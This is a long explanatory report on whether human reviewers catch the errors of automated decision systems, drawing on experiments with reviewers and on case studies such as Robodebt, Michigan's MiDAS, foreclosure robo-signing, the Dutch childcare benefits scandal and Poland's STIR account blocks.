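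Canada already has something like the first stage. Federal agencies must complete and publish an impact assessment before using an automated decision system, but they do not need public approval. That approval is the more demanding part of Green's proposal and perhaps the less reliable one, because a legislature that wants to collect more tax may approve a weak system. A public justification also goes out of date when the agency changes the program, and it gives Marta no remedy in her own case.

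Regulators have accepted part of the criticism. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a human to the process is not enough in itself. The EDPS's later checklist is in effect a reply to Green, based on the view that people oversee machines badly when they lack time, training and authority. That view is plausible, but a checklist cannot show whether better conditions solve the problem, which is an empirical question.

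Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the law encourages empty claims about a "human in the loop". When a rule applies only to solely automated decisions, a firm can escape it by saying that a person is involved, and outsiders may learn very little about what that person does. They recommend asking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it. The Amsterdam court asked Uber much the same question.

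Baum and Laux suggest that the AI Act's approach may protect people better than Article 22. Under the wording of Article 22, the test is whether a person took part in the decision, and a clerk who approves everything can meet it. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so someone must be prepared to notice a fault and able to intervene. Baum and Laux also see a conflict in having one person both take part in decisions and oversee the system, since somebody who has to keep decisions moving may lose the distance needed to question it. They propose adding independent supervisors who look at patterns across many cases.

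The argument is conceptual and compares a conscientious supervisor with a careless approver. European regulators and the Amsterdam court already read more into Article 22 than its wording requires, so the two articles differ less in practice than in wording. Green's evidence concerns people who judge individual decisions as the algorithm produces them, so it does not directly count against supervisors who watch the whole system.

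Which arrangement protects owners better depends on the error. If an update makes the matching program ignore tax numbers, a supervisor who sees levies double overnight can stop the program and protect thousands of people, while Jonas and his colleagues might approve most of the wrong levies one at a time. If the program confused just two people with similar names, the mistake would not show up in any total. Marta would need a person or a program to compare the two tax numbers before the money left her account.

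## Do human reviewers catch machine errors in experiments?

Even if the tax office gave Jonas ten minutes for each levy instead of 72 seconds and added both tax numbers to his screen, he could still approve the levy on Marta's account without noticing that the numbers differ. Experiments can measure how often people miss such errors, because the researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong.

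### From flight simulators to civil servants

Early experiments on automation bias came from aviation. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch instruments in a simulated flight and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended an action that the other instruments contradicted, about two-thirds of the students followed the recommendation.

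Twenty years later, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release and whether borrowers would repay. Seeing an algorithm's risk score improved the predictions, but participants who saw the scores for defendants still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They could not judge how accurate the score was, so they did not know when to depart from it.

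Officials may behave differently from students and online workers. In three Dutch experiments published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, the last with 1,345 civil servants, people did not follow a prediction more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In one of the earlier experiments, participants followed advice more when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit checks had made them wary.

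In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Combining people and AI produced gains when the people were better than the AI at the task. In-Mind's review article *Human oversight of AI* adds that overseers sometimes introduce errors into accurate output.

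A reviewer is therefore most useful when he has information that the program lacks. An official who has met Marta has such information, but Jonas, who sees only the program's data, may not.

### Bankers and recruiters who ignored the advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest experiments with professionals, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or played a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. A banker's pay depended on how much one of the borrowers she chose had repaid.

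The researchers randomly gave participants no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. They told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants picked the applicant the AI rated higher only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even when its grades for the two were far apart. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, and participants were no more willing to follow the fair one. The researchers concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

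The generic AI still changed who got the money and the jobs. Participants favoured women without AI but men with the generic AI, and they became less likely to choose Italians. A small bias in the same direction over thousands of decisions can change the overall result even if each person rejects most of the advice. Participants often overrode the advice, but this did not cancel the bias because they weren't targeting the discriminatory recommendations.

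This result weakens the case for relying on independent-minded reviewers to protect owners. If Jonas often disagrees with the program, but for reasons unrelated to its mistakes, he protects Marta little better than a colleague who always agrees with it. The task was simplified, though. Participants could not look at an applicant's file or telephone her, and they got no feedback to help them learn when the AI was right.

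### Checking the output of language models

A language model gives a reviewer sentences instead of a grade, and a wrong sentence can sound as good as a right one. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment on how this affects 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw what looked like a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions into the test and set how many were wrong, from none to 21.

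Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right, while those with the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate, got 76%. But wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy, mostly on easy questions, where they cut it by two-thirds. Caseworkers without a chatbot usually answered these questions correctly, so the wrong suggestions led people to miss questions they could have answered on their own.

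The same caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65% on hard questions. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau", and suggest that caseworkers may distrust the chatbot or be unable to tell good answers from bad. If they can't tell, instructing them to be more sceptical would make them reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

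Reviewers do better when they can check the answer against a document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested the task nearest to a levy. A default judgment is a ruling for the creditor when the debtor doesn't answer the claim, and it can lead to the seizure of wages. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each one twelve debt files from the Los Angeles courts, with up to ten minutes per file. The students checked seven legal requirements, such as whether the company suing could prove that it had bought the debt. In half of the reviews, students had an assistant built on a language model, which recommended an answer on each requirement and linked it to the passage in the file that it relied on.

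The students with the assistant judged about 5 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and spent a quarter less time on each. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. These errors lowered accuracy less than the good recommendations raised it. The gains were largest where a student had to search many pages for a date or an amount, which takes longer to find than to check.

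The files contained too few serious errors for the study to show how well people catch them. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have blocked the judgment. The unaided students rejected the judgment in 8 of these reviews (73%) and the assisted students in 9 (82%).

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians in a study by Biro and colleagues caught between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI drafts of messages to patients. They missed omissions about as often as false statements. Leaving the tax number out of a draft letter to Marta would be an omission, and a busy official might well sign the letter.

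Some of the most realistic trials don't measure whether reviewers catch errors. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. The model drafted follow-up questions for workers and employers, which the officials could edit. The officials rated the tool highly, and their work was much better than the historical record. But officials in the trial who handled the same kind of cases without AI did equally well and worked just as fast. An agency that relied on its staff's opinions or a comparison with past cases would have credited the tool with the improvement.

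For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly gave some of 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan a legal assistant called JudgeGPT. They estimate that the tool and training in how to use it led to 1,848 more cases being resolved a year in a district with a median share of judges given the tool. Appeals fell slightly, which is encouraging about quality, but an appeal reveals a machine's mistake only if one of the parties notices it and can afford to challenge it.

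### Reviewing a program that is nearly always right

In the Los Angeles experiment, most of the unaided students' rejections were mistaken. Six of the 204 files they reviewed lacked proof of who owned the debt. The published rates imply that the students rejected three of those six, along with about 22 files in which the creditor had sufficient proof.

When errors are rare, a fallible reviewer can make more mistaken reversals than correct ones. Suppose Jonas reviews 10,000 proposed levies, of which 200 are wrong. He reverses half of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 2% of the 9,800 right ones. That makes 100 correct reversals and 196 mistaken ones. About two-thirds of his reversals are mistakes, although he approves 98% of the levies he should approve.

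The share of his reversals that are correct is

> (w × c) ÷ (w × c + (1 − w) × m),

where w is the share of levies that are wrong, c is the share of the wrong ones that he catches, and m is the share of the right ones that he mistakenly reverses. If the program improves until only 0.5% of levies are wrong, Jonas makes 25 good reversals and 199 bad ones, so only about one in nine is correct. If 20% are wrong, he makes 1,000 good reversals and 160 bad ones. He is equally skilled in each case, but he looks like a nuisance in one office and a hero in the other.

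Without Jonas, the office would make 200 mistakes. With him it makes 296, because he misses 100 wrong levies and reverses 196 correct ones. To reduce the total, he would have to reverse fewer than about 1% of the correct levies.

A mistaken levy and a mistaken reversal count equally in that total, but they usually aren't equally bad. At the earlier figures of $6,000 in harm per wrong levy and $40 per check, Jonas prevents $600,000 of harm for $400,000 of work. That leaves $200,000 to set against his 196 bad reversals, so his review is worth its cost as long as a bad reversal costs less than about $1,020 on average. The cost is probably lower than that if the office can levy the real debtor a month later, but it may be the whole debt if he empties his account in the meantime.

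The office can get most of the benefit without the bad reversals if Jonas's doubt only pauses a levy. Somebody then compares the tax numbers in his 296 doubtful cases, which is much less work than doing it for 10,000. (A program could compare all 10,000 for very little, so Jonas should concentrate on whatever the program can't compare.)

The override rate reveals little about any of this. Each of the following reviewers reverses 100 levies out of 10,000, a rate of 1%.

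| Wrong levies proposed | What the reviewer does | Wrong levies that still go out | Right levies reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Catches all of them | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | Catches half | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Catches one in ten | 900 | 0 |
| 200 | Reverses 100 levies at random | 198 | 98 |

A low rate proves neither that the program is accurate nor that the officials are rubber-stamping. To find out, the office needs people who don't know the outcome to recheck separate random samples of the levies Jonas approved and those he reversed. The sample of approved levies has to be large because, even for the reviewer in the second row, only about one in a hundred approved levies is wrong.

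### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers who study detection distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a wrong case from a right one, from response bias, which is how readily the person calls a case wrong. An error rate mixes the two. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), reviewing decades of work on monitoring, notes that decision aids can shift the bias without changing the sensitivity. Much of what offices do to keep reviewers alert can likewise change how readily they call a case wrong without making them better at telling wrong cases from right ones. This limit matters most when errors are rare.

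Suppose a stern memo makes Jonas more suspicious but no better at spotting mismatches, and he now reverses 5% of the correct levies instead of 2%. Under the standard statistical model of detection, his catch rate would rise from 50% to about 66%. He would then make 132 correct reversals and 490 mistaken ones. Thirty-two more wrongly levied people would keep their money, but he would also make 294 more mistaken reversals.

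Reviewers who must record their own judgment before seeing the machine's answer can't simply adopt it. In a 2021 online experiment about replacing ingredients in meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways to make people stop and think. The designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who first recorded a provisional finding agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. That looks more like a general shift away from the AI's answers than better detection of its errors. Recording a judgment first also means doing the whole job unaided, which loses the time the machine was meant to save.

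**Showing uncertainty.** Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that showing an AI's confidence helped people predicting others' incomes know when to trust it, but didn't make the joint decisions more accurate. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three kinds of warning, including one that highlighted uncertain parts of a language model's advice. About 400 online workers answered logic questions and estimated quantities before and after seeing the advice. The warnings made them rely less on wrong advice but generally did not make them better at choosing when to rely on it. A confidence score also depends on what the program has checked. A program that never compared tax numbers could report high confidence that Marta was the debtor.

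The machine can give the reviewer evidence for and against several answers instead of a single recommendation. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people chose the legal provision that applied to a report of illegal online content. When the AI made an error, those who used such a tool picked the right provision 28 percentage points more often than those who saw a conventional explanation. This is the largest improvement in the group, but it covers only the cases where the AI was wrong. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), arguments for both answers also helped when the language model was wrong, but the method had no overall advantage. If only one levy in fifty is wrong, a method that makes reviewers slightly worse on the other 49 can easily do more harm than good.

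The case for planting known errors among the decisions that reviewers check rests on research into visual search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for objects in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff examine bags. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments traced the effect to response bias, meaning that people who rarely find anything become quicker to say that nothing is there. Short sessions with many objects to find and immediate feedback reduced this bias, and the improvement lasted through a following period with few objects.

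An office could give Jonas twenty test files each morning, half of them wrong, and tell him at once which errors he missed. This takes up working time, and the office must ensure that no levy from a test file reaches a bank. It should also expect more reversals of correct decisions, because the method makes him more likely to suspect an error without necessarily making him better at recognising one. The method suits an office where a reversal only pauses the levy.

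Many offices require a written reason only when an official departs from the program, so agreeing saves time. If a reason takes a minute to write, Jonas spends about five hours explaining his 296 reversals and no time explaining his 9,704 approvals. If the office also required reasons for agreement, he would spend about twenty working days writing them, and would probably paste the same sentence into most.

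There appear to be no direct tests of a rule that officials must justify agreement as well as disagreement, but there is some indirect evidence for it. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka and colleagues told some students that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer automation errors. A simpler rule might require Jonas to type the last three digits of both tax numbers before he approves a levy. He would have to look at both numbers to do so, and the entry would also be evidence of review if Marta sued.

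Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people who checked the work of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. Participants overlooked small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. An office that adopted such a display would probably get faster and more confident decisions, but not more accurate ones.

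Training can also steer people towards using AI for tasks they can check. Judges in Pakistan who learned to use JudgeGPT relied on it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where a false answer is harder to detect. This shift does not improve judges' ability to detect errors, but they need that ability less often. In a levy program, the equivalent would be to send officials only cases they can settle with a document.

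### Officials with targets and superiors

Most of these results come from people who had no career at stake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on overseeing AI is mostly theory or controlled studies with artificial checking tasks, and that both have become detached from how people do the work. The law students in Los Angeles received a $100 gift card and dinner. They had no backlog or supervisor, and they would never see the debtor or the creditor again.

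Jonas's superiors see only some of his mistakes. When he wrongly reverses a levy, the debt stays on the books and somebody asks why. When he wrongly approves one, nobody finds out unless Marta complains and wins. By the arithmetic above, a manager who checked only his reversals would find him wrong twice as often as right, and might reasonably tell him to interfere less. If he stopped reversing levies altogether, he would approve all 200 wrong ones, and the manager would find no mistakes.

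Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants after the experiment. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. This was a small sample of volunteers, but their answers suggest a kind of deference that an experiment with individual choices can't measure. A banker might recognise that a program treats a customer unfairly and still follow it because the bank bought the program. Many participants also asked for better guidance on when to override, which an employer could easily provide.

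Laboratory conditions can also make reviewers look worse than they are. An experienced official has seen hundreds of levies and may know that one data source is unreliable. He can telephone the owner or ask a colleague. Gosciak and colleagues asked their caseworkers not to use other tools, and 37% of them failed a test of whether they were paying attention, which says something about the effort people put into an online questionnaire. (It may also say something about the attention of people at work, and for that reason the researchers kept them in the sample.)

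The students in Los Angeles also had more time, with ten minutes per file and a checklist, while the court's own attorneys have about four minutes. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had not rejected any on the grounds that the researchers examined, although six had defects serious enough to block the judgment. The students, who were new to the work and had no AI, rejected most files with such defects. They also rejected many good ones, so the court's reluctance to reject requests may have spared some creditors an unjustified refusal. But the court did not catch the defects in those six cases, and the debtors, who had not come to defend themselves, had no other reviewer.

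## What happened when officials and firms reviewed machine decisions in bulk?

Inquiries and lawsuits sometimes force an agency to reopen thousands of old decisions. Investigators can then see how often staff let errors through under their usual workload and managers, conditions that experiments don't reproduce well. In the best-documented cases, human involvement ranged from almost none to signing every order.

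### Robodebt in Australia

Australia calculates welfare benefits from a person's earnings each fortnight, but its tax office may know only what an employer paid her over a year. The Department of Human Services' debt-recovery scheme, Robodebt, estimated fortnightly earnings from the annual figure. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains that software divided the annual income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match the income the person had reported.

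Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The software would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Before Robodebt began in 2015, officials mostly used annual tax data as a lead, and could then ask the employer for payslips. Robodebt left it to the recipient to disprove the debt. The scheme covered overpayments from as far back as 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the financial regulator APRA's summary of the later inquiry. Some people therefore needed payslips that were several years old.

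People could ask for a review but often got little from it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how the department had calculated a debt and, during some periods, gave no phone number. The department hired short-term staff who lacked the expertise to handle the inquiries. The commission also received evidence that Centrelink, the benefits office, refused to review debts unless people sent bank statements or payslips.

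Some reviewers did find the fault. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and it went on using averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn that the argument had worked.

Deanna Amato's case ended the practice. The government had taken her tax refund of about A$1,700 to pay a Robodebt. After she sued, the department obtained her actual pay records and found that she owed A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt had no proper legal basis.

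Under Robodebt, the Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the debts raised at A$1.7 billion, and Information Age reports that 526,000 people received notices. None of these figures is an error rate. Some recipients had probably received too much, but averaging could not identify them. The government therefore reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

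The New Daily values the 2020 settlement with victims at A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and A$112 million was compensation. Victims appealed after the commission uncovered new evidence about what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The commission also recommended a legal framework for automated decisions that would provide a clear route to review and let independent experts examine the algorithms. The government accepted this in principle.

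### Michigan's computer and its investigators

Michigan automated fraud accusations as well as debts. Its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) around 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the software sent claimants a questionnaire when employers' wage reports did not match their claims. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. The system treated failure to respond as intentional fraud. It treated certain multiple-choice answers the same way, even if the claimant indicated elsewhere on the form that she had not meant to mislead anyone.

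The software then billed the claimant for repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the sum. If she neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it had her tax refunds intercepted, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency garnished her wages. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

In 2015 the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases, and it later re-examined the old findings. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided from the 22,589 that it had started and passed to an investigator. The agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings in the computer's cases and 44% in the investigators' cases. (The figure of 93% that often appears in accounts of MiDAS comes from an earlier stage,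 when the agency had overturned 20,965 of the first 22,427 findings, according to the Associated Press (2017).)

Human investigators may have halved the error rate, but the agency did not assign cases at random, and the cases they handled probably differed from the rest. Those cases involved contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so they may have included a larger share of people who replied. The totals also leave out 4,955 findings that claimants had already taken through appeals.

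The investigators' fraud findings failed 44% of the time, even though the investigators had training and could contact the claimant. That rate is more informative than the difference between the groups. According to the federal court, staff who decided fraud cases applied the same "logic trees", or decision rules, as the software. An investigator who followed these rules had to find fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered, whatever she thought of the case.

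The rules also set out how staff should handle missing wage data. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account of the cases with staff involvement, reports that the agency had averaged wages over a quarter in 72% of the reversals. Robodebt made the same mistake on a larger scale. Carefully rechecking the average would not have caught it, because the error was in the rule.

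In another 15% of the reversals, reviewers reached the claimant and got information that the agency had not had. These cases are stronger evidence for the value of human review, although the calls came up to four years late.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much but had not intended fraud, so she owed the debt but not the penalty. Many people had also not yet paid when the agency reversed the finding, and in the interim account it owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases. The full review led to $20.8 million in refunds.

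CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had proposed a system with more human involvement. The software would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it, but an examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". An examiner in a hurry would have found it easier to agree with the software, and one who disagreed would have had to explain herself to a manager who wanted more fraud findings. The penalties also brought in money, and the agency fund that received them grew from about $3 million in 2011 to over $150 million in 2016.

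The lawsuit also showed how hard it can be to establish whether a person made a decision. The agency's witness said that an examiner had made the findings against Kristen Mendyk. But each change of status in the system's log had the label "batch", which was used for automatic steps, and the changes came within seconds of one another. The agency had sent its questionnaire and findings to an address she had left, and it collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She admitted misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake.

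Michigan took much longer to repay the money than to collect it. In April 2019 the state's Supreme Court limited a class action to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to Legal News. Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement, more than eight years after the suit began. WXYZ's *3,000 Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that 3,206 people qualified. They recovered their losses of about $5.2 million and shared another $3 million, or roughly $940 each, with extra awards for hardship.

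Trained staff at the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency have made all its fraud decisions since August 2015, and a state law now forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. Neither change paused enforcement while claimants contested a decision. The agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025) describes a settlement covering more than 23,000 people who say the agency told them to repay benefits before it had dealt with their protests or appeals. The average award is just over $1,400.

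### Foreclosure affidavits signed in bulk

American mortgage companies had people sign every case, but the signers hardly reviewed them. The companies did not use artificial intelligence, so these failures came from volume and incentives.

In about half of the states, a lender must go to court to foreclose, or have a house sold to pay off the mortgage. If the homeowner raises no real dispute, the lender can usually win without a trial by filing an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the loan records. The law therefore requires a person to check the records and swear to having done so.

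When defaults soared after 2007, mortgage companies had employees sign foreclosure affidavits all day to meet court requirements, which became known as robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute. In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a volunteer lawyer for a Maine homeowner named Nicolle Bradbury, questioned him under oath. Stephan agreed that he knew nothing about an affidavit's contents except the borrower's name, the figures and whether he had authority to sign. That September GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states.

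Bradbury had fallen behind on her mortgage, as had most homeowners in these cases. Federal examiners read about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 companies and found that the borrowers had been seriously behind. In a small number of files, the sale should still not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was in bankruptcy, had military protection or was paying under a trial agreement. The figures Stephan looked at did not include these facts.

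Regulators then ordered the companies to hire consultants for a fuller review. The consultants found errors that called for compensation in about 6.5% of the files they completed. By early 2013 the consultants had cost close to $2 billion, and the regulators stopped most of the reviews. The companies instead paid $3.6 billion to about four million borrowers, with the smallest payments at $300. The borrowers were sorted into broad categories, and nobody determined whether each of them had been harmed.

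In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers (the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures) reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. About $1.5 billion of it went to people who had lost their homes between 2008 and 2011. They received about $1,480 each, whether or not the foreclosure was justified, and could still sue.

The settlement's rules were more specific than the laws on human involvement in automated decisions. The servicers had to employ enough people to check sworn documents and give those people reasonable time to do it. They could not pay staff or contractors by volume in ways that encouraged haste.

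Courts accepted the signatures for years because a signed affidavit looks the same whether or not the signer has read the file. Finding out whether the signer had read it required questioning them, as the Amsterdam judges later questioned Uber about its fraud team, and most homeowners had no lawyer to do this.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance and can reclaim it from those not entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the high-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information on why the model had given an application a high score. The model had treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk.

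An official in this position knows that something is supposed to be wrong with the file, but not what. She may search until she finds a missing signature or a late payment to the childminder. If the score was based on nationality, she cannot tell, and so cannot discount it. She might have done better without a score, because she would have had no reason to distrust the parent.

When an official found a fault, the authority made the problem far worse by reading the law as all or nothing. A parent who could not prove she had paid a small part of her own contribution had to repay the allowance for the whole year, often tens of thousands of euros. The Raad van State, which had objected to the "black box" in the nitrogen cases, upheld this reading until October 2019 and acknowledged in 2021 that it had kept to it for too long. A parliamentary committee found in 2020 that the authority had also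 treated whole groups of parents as suspects and had withheld relevant documents from the courts.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It promised every recognised victim at least €30,000 and had recognised more than 40,000 parents by 2025. This number does not show the risk model's error rate, because these parents had applied for redress and many were harmed by the harsh rules or the group investigations, with no risk score involved.

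### Blocked business accounts in Poland

In Poland, the tax administration can freeze a business's bank accounts when it suspects VAT fraud, but an official must order the freeze. In a common form of this fraud, one company charges its customers VAT and disappears without paying it to the state, while another company further along the chain claims the same VAT back.

*Pre-crime at the tax office* (Szczygieł, 2020) describes the system behind these blocks, known by its Polish abbreviation, STIR. A clearing house owned by the banks and the central bank collects data on business accounts every day, and its software assigns businesses a risk indicator. Analysts at the revenue administration read daily reports on suspicious businesses and submit proposals to its head, who decides. Since 2019 some regional heads have also been able to decide. The first block lasts up to 72 hours. Officials can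 extend it by up to three months if they have good reason to fear that the business will not pay a tax liability of more than €10,000.

The software flags far more businesses than officials act against. The Polish Ministry of Finance's *Odpowiedź na interpelację w sprawie spadku efektywności zastosowania w 2024 r* (2025), an answer to a member of parliament, reports 41,000 high-risk businesses in 2019 and 126,000 in 2024. The administration ordered 258 blocks in 2024, or about one for every 490 flagged businesses.

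The override rate for this system depends on what counts as a proposal to block. Officials reject 99.8% of proposals if every flag counts as one, but the rate may be close to zero if only the analysts' proposals count. The ministry keeps no statistics on how many flagged businesses its staff examined further, so outsiders cannot tell which of the 126,000 a person looked at.

Once officials had blocked an account, they almost always extended the block. By the figures in the Polish Ministry of Finance's *Odpowiedź na interpelację* (2026), they ordered 1,868 blocks between January 2019 and June 2026 and extended all but about seven. Adding up its annual tables gives these results for businesses that objected to an extension:

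| Who reviewed the extension | Challenges | Won by the business | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The revenue administration, on a complaint | 656 | 28 | 4% |
| Regional administrative courts | 338 | 57 | 17% |
| Supreme Administrative Court, on a business's appeal | 82 | 5 | 6% |

The regional courts found fault with the orders four times as often as the administration did when it reviewed them itself, but the courts saw only the cases that owners thought worth a lawsuit. About two-thirds of the blocked businesses never complained. The suspicions against them may have been right, since a company set up to vanish would not hire a lawyer, but some may have been honest firms that could not afford one after losing access to their money.

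The Polish Ministry of Finance regards these results as evidence that its officials mostly act correctly. In its *Odpowiedź na interpelację w sprawie stosowania przepisów dotyczących blokady rachunków bankowych* (2026), the ministry counts only six blocks between 2022 and 2025 in which nobody ultimately confirmed a risk of tax fraud, and says those cases revealed other risks, such as money laundering. Its July tables show 34 defeats in the regional courts over the same four years. The two numbers measure different things, because a court can annul a badly reasoned order against a real fraudster or uphold a reasonable one against an honest trader.

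In *The Assessment of the Bank Account Blockade by the Use of STIR*, Witczak and Valihura (2026) studied seven judgments of the Supreme Administrative Court from 2022 to 2024. The court sided with the administration in all seven, and Witczak and Valihura conclude that the administration does not abuse its power to block accounts. The sample is small, and every dispute in it had already been through a lower court. They also cite a less favourable study of regional rulings, in which Kwietko-Bębnowski blamed blocks on officials' ignorance of how businesses operate and on minor discrepancies between invoices and payments.

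An owner has to fight the block without knowing what started it, because the risk algorithms are generally secret and she does not receive her risk indicator, according to Witczak's *The Blockade of Bank Account by the Use of STIR* (2022). She can appeal only against an extension of the block, not against the initial 72 hours. The administration then has seven days to decide her complaint and a court has 30 days to decide a lawsuit, according to the Polish Ministry of Finance's *Odpowiedź na interpelację w sprawie używania Systemu Teleinformatycznego Izby Rozliczeniowej (STIR)* (2025). A court that meets its deadline can rule before three months are up, but by then the firm may have missed its payroll, since the procedure for releasing money for wages is slow. The ministry was not working on any legislation to compensate businesses for unjustified blocks.

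The power does not cover accounts people use for private purposes, so it could be used on Marta's bakery's account but not on her savings. But unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Polish tax law gives her company a decision by an official before the freeze and access to a judge afterwards.

### Swimming pools in France

Successful review leaves few records. When an official catches a mistake and stops it, no inquiry follows, and the person affected may never hear of it. Inquiries are held after harm has occurred, so a collection of them makes review look worse than it is and cannot show how often it fails in an ordinary office. Most public accounts of successful review come from the agencies that claim the success, and these accounts are weaker evidence than testimony under oath.

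The French search for undeclared swimming pools may be an example of officials reviewing machine decisions in bulk. A pool raises the tax on a house, and owners have to declare it. From 2021 the tax administration, the DGFiP, used AI to look for pools in aerial photographs and compared the results with its own records. A trial in nine of France's roughly 100 départements found 20,356 undeclared pools and brought in about €10 million.

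French press reports in 2022 put the software's error rate at about 30% and described solar panels mistaken for pools. According to the DGFiP, an official checks every result, and the administration then asks the owner to declare the pool before taxing her. If 30% of the software's finds in the trial were wrong, and the 20,356 were those left after the checks, officials would have rejected about 8,700. An owner could still correct an error that officials missed by replying that she had solar panels.

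An information report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, evaluates the project positively but raises questions about it. Neither the error rate nor the revenue shows how many owners paid tax on a pool they did not have.

The same administration did much worse with an online tool where owners declare who lives in their property. The Assemblée nationale's finance committee heard that the tool had serious malfunctions in the 2023 campaign, and the tax office still had to cancel very large amounts of tax after an improved campaign in 2024. So the pool project must owe its results partly to a task that was well suited to review, and not only to a careful institution.

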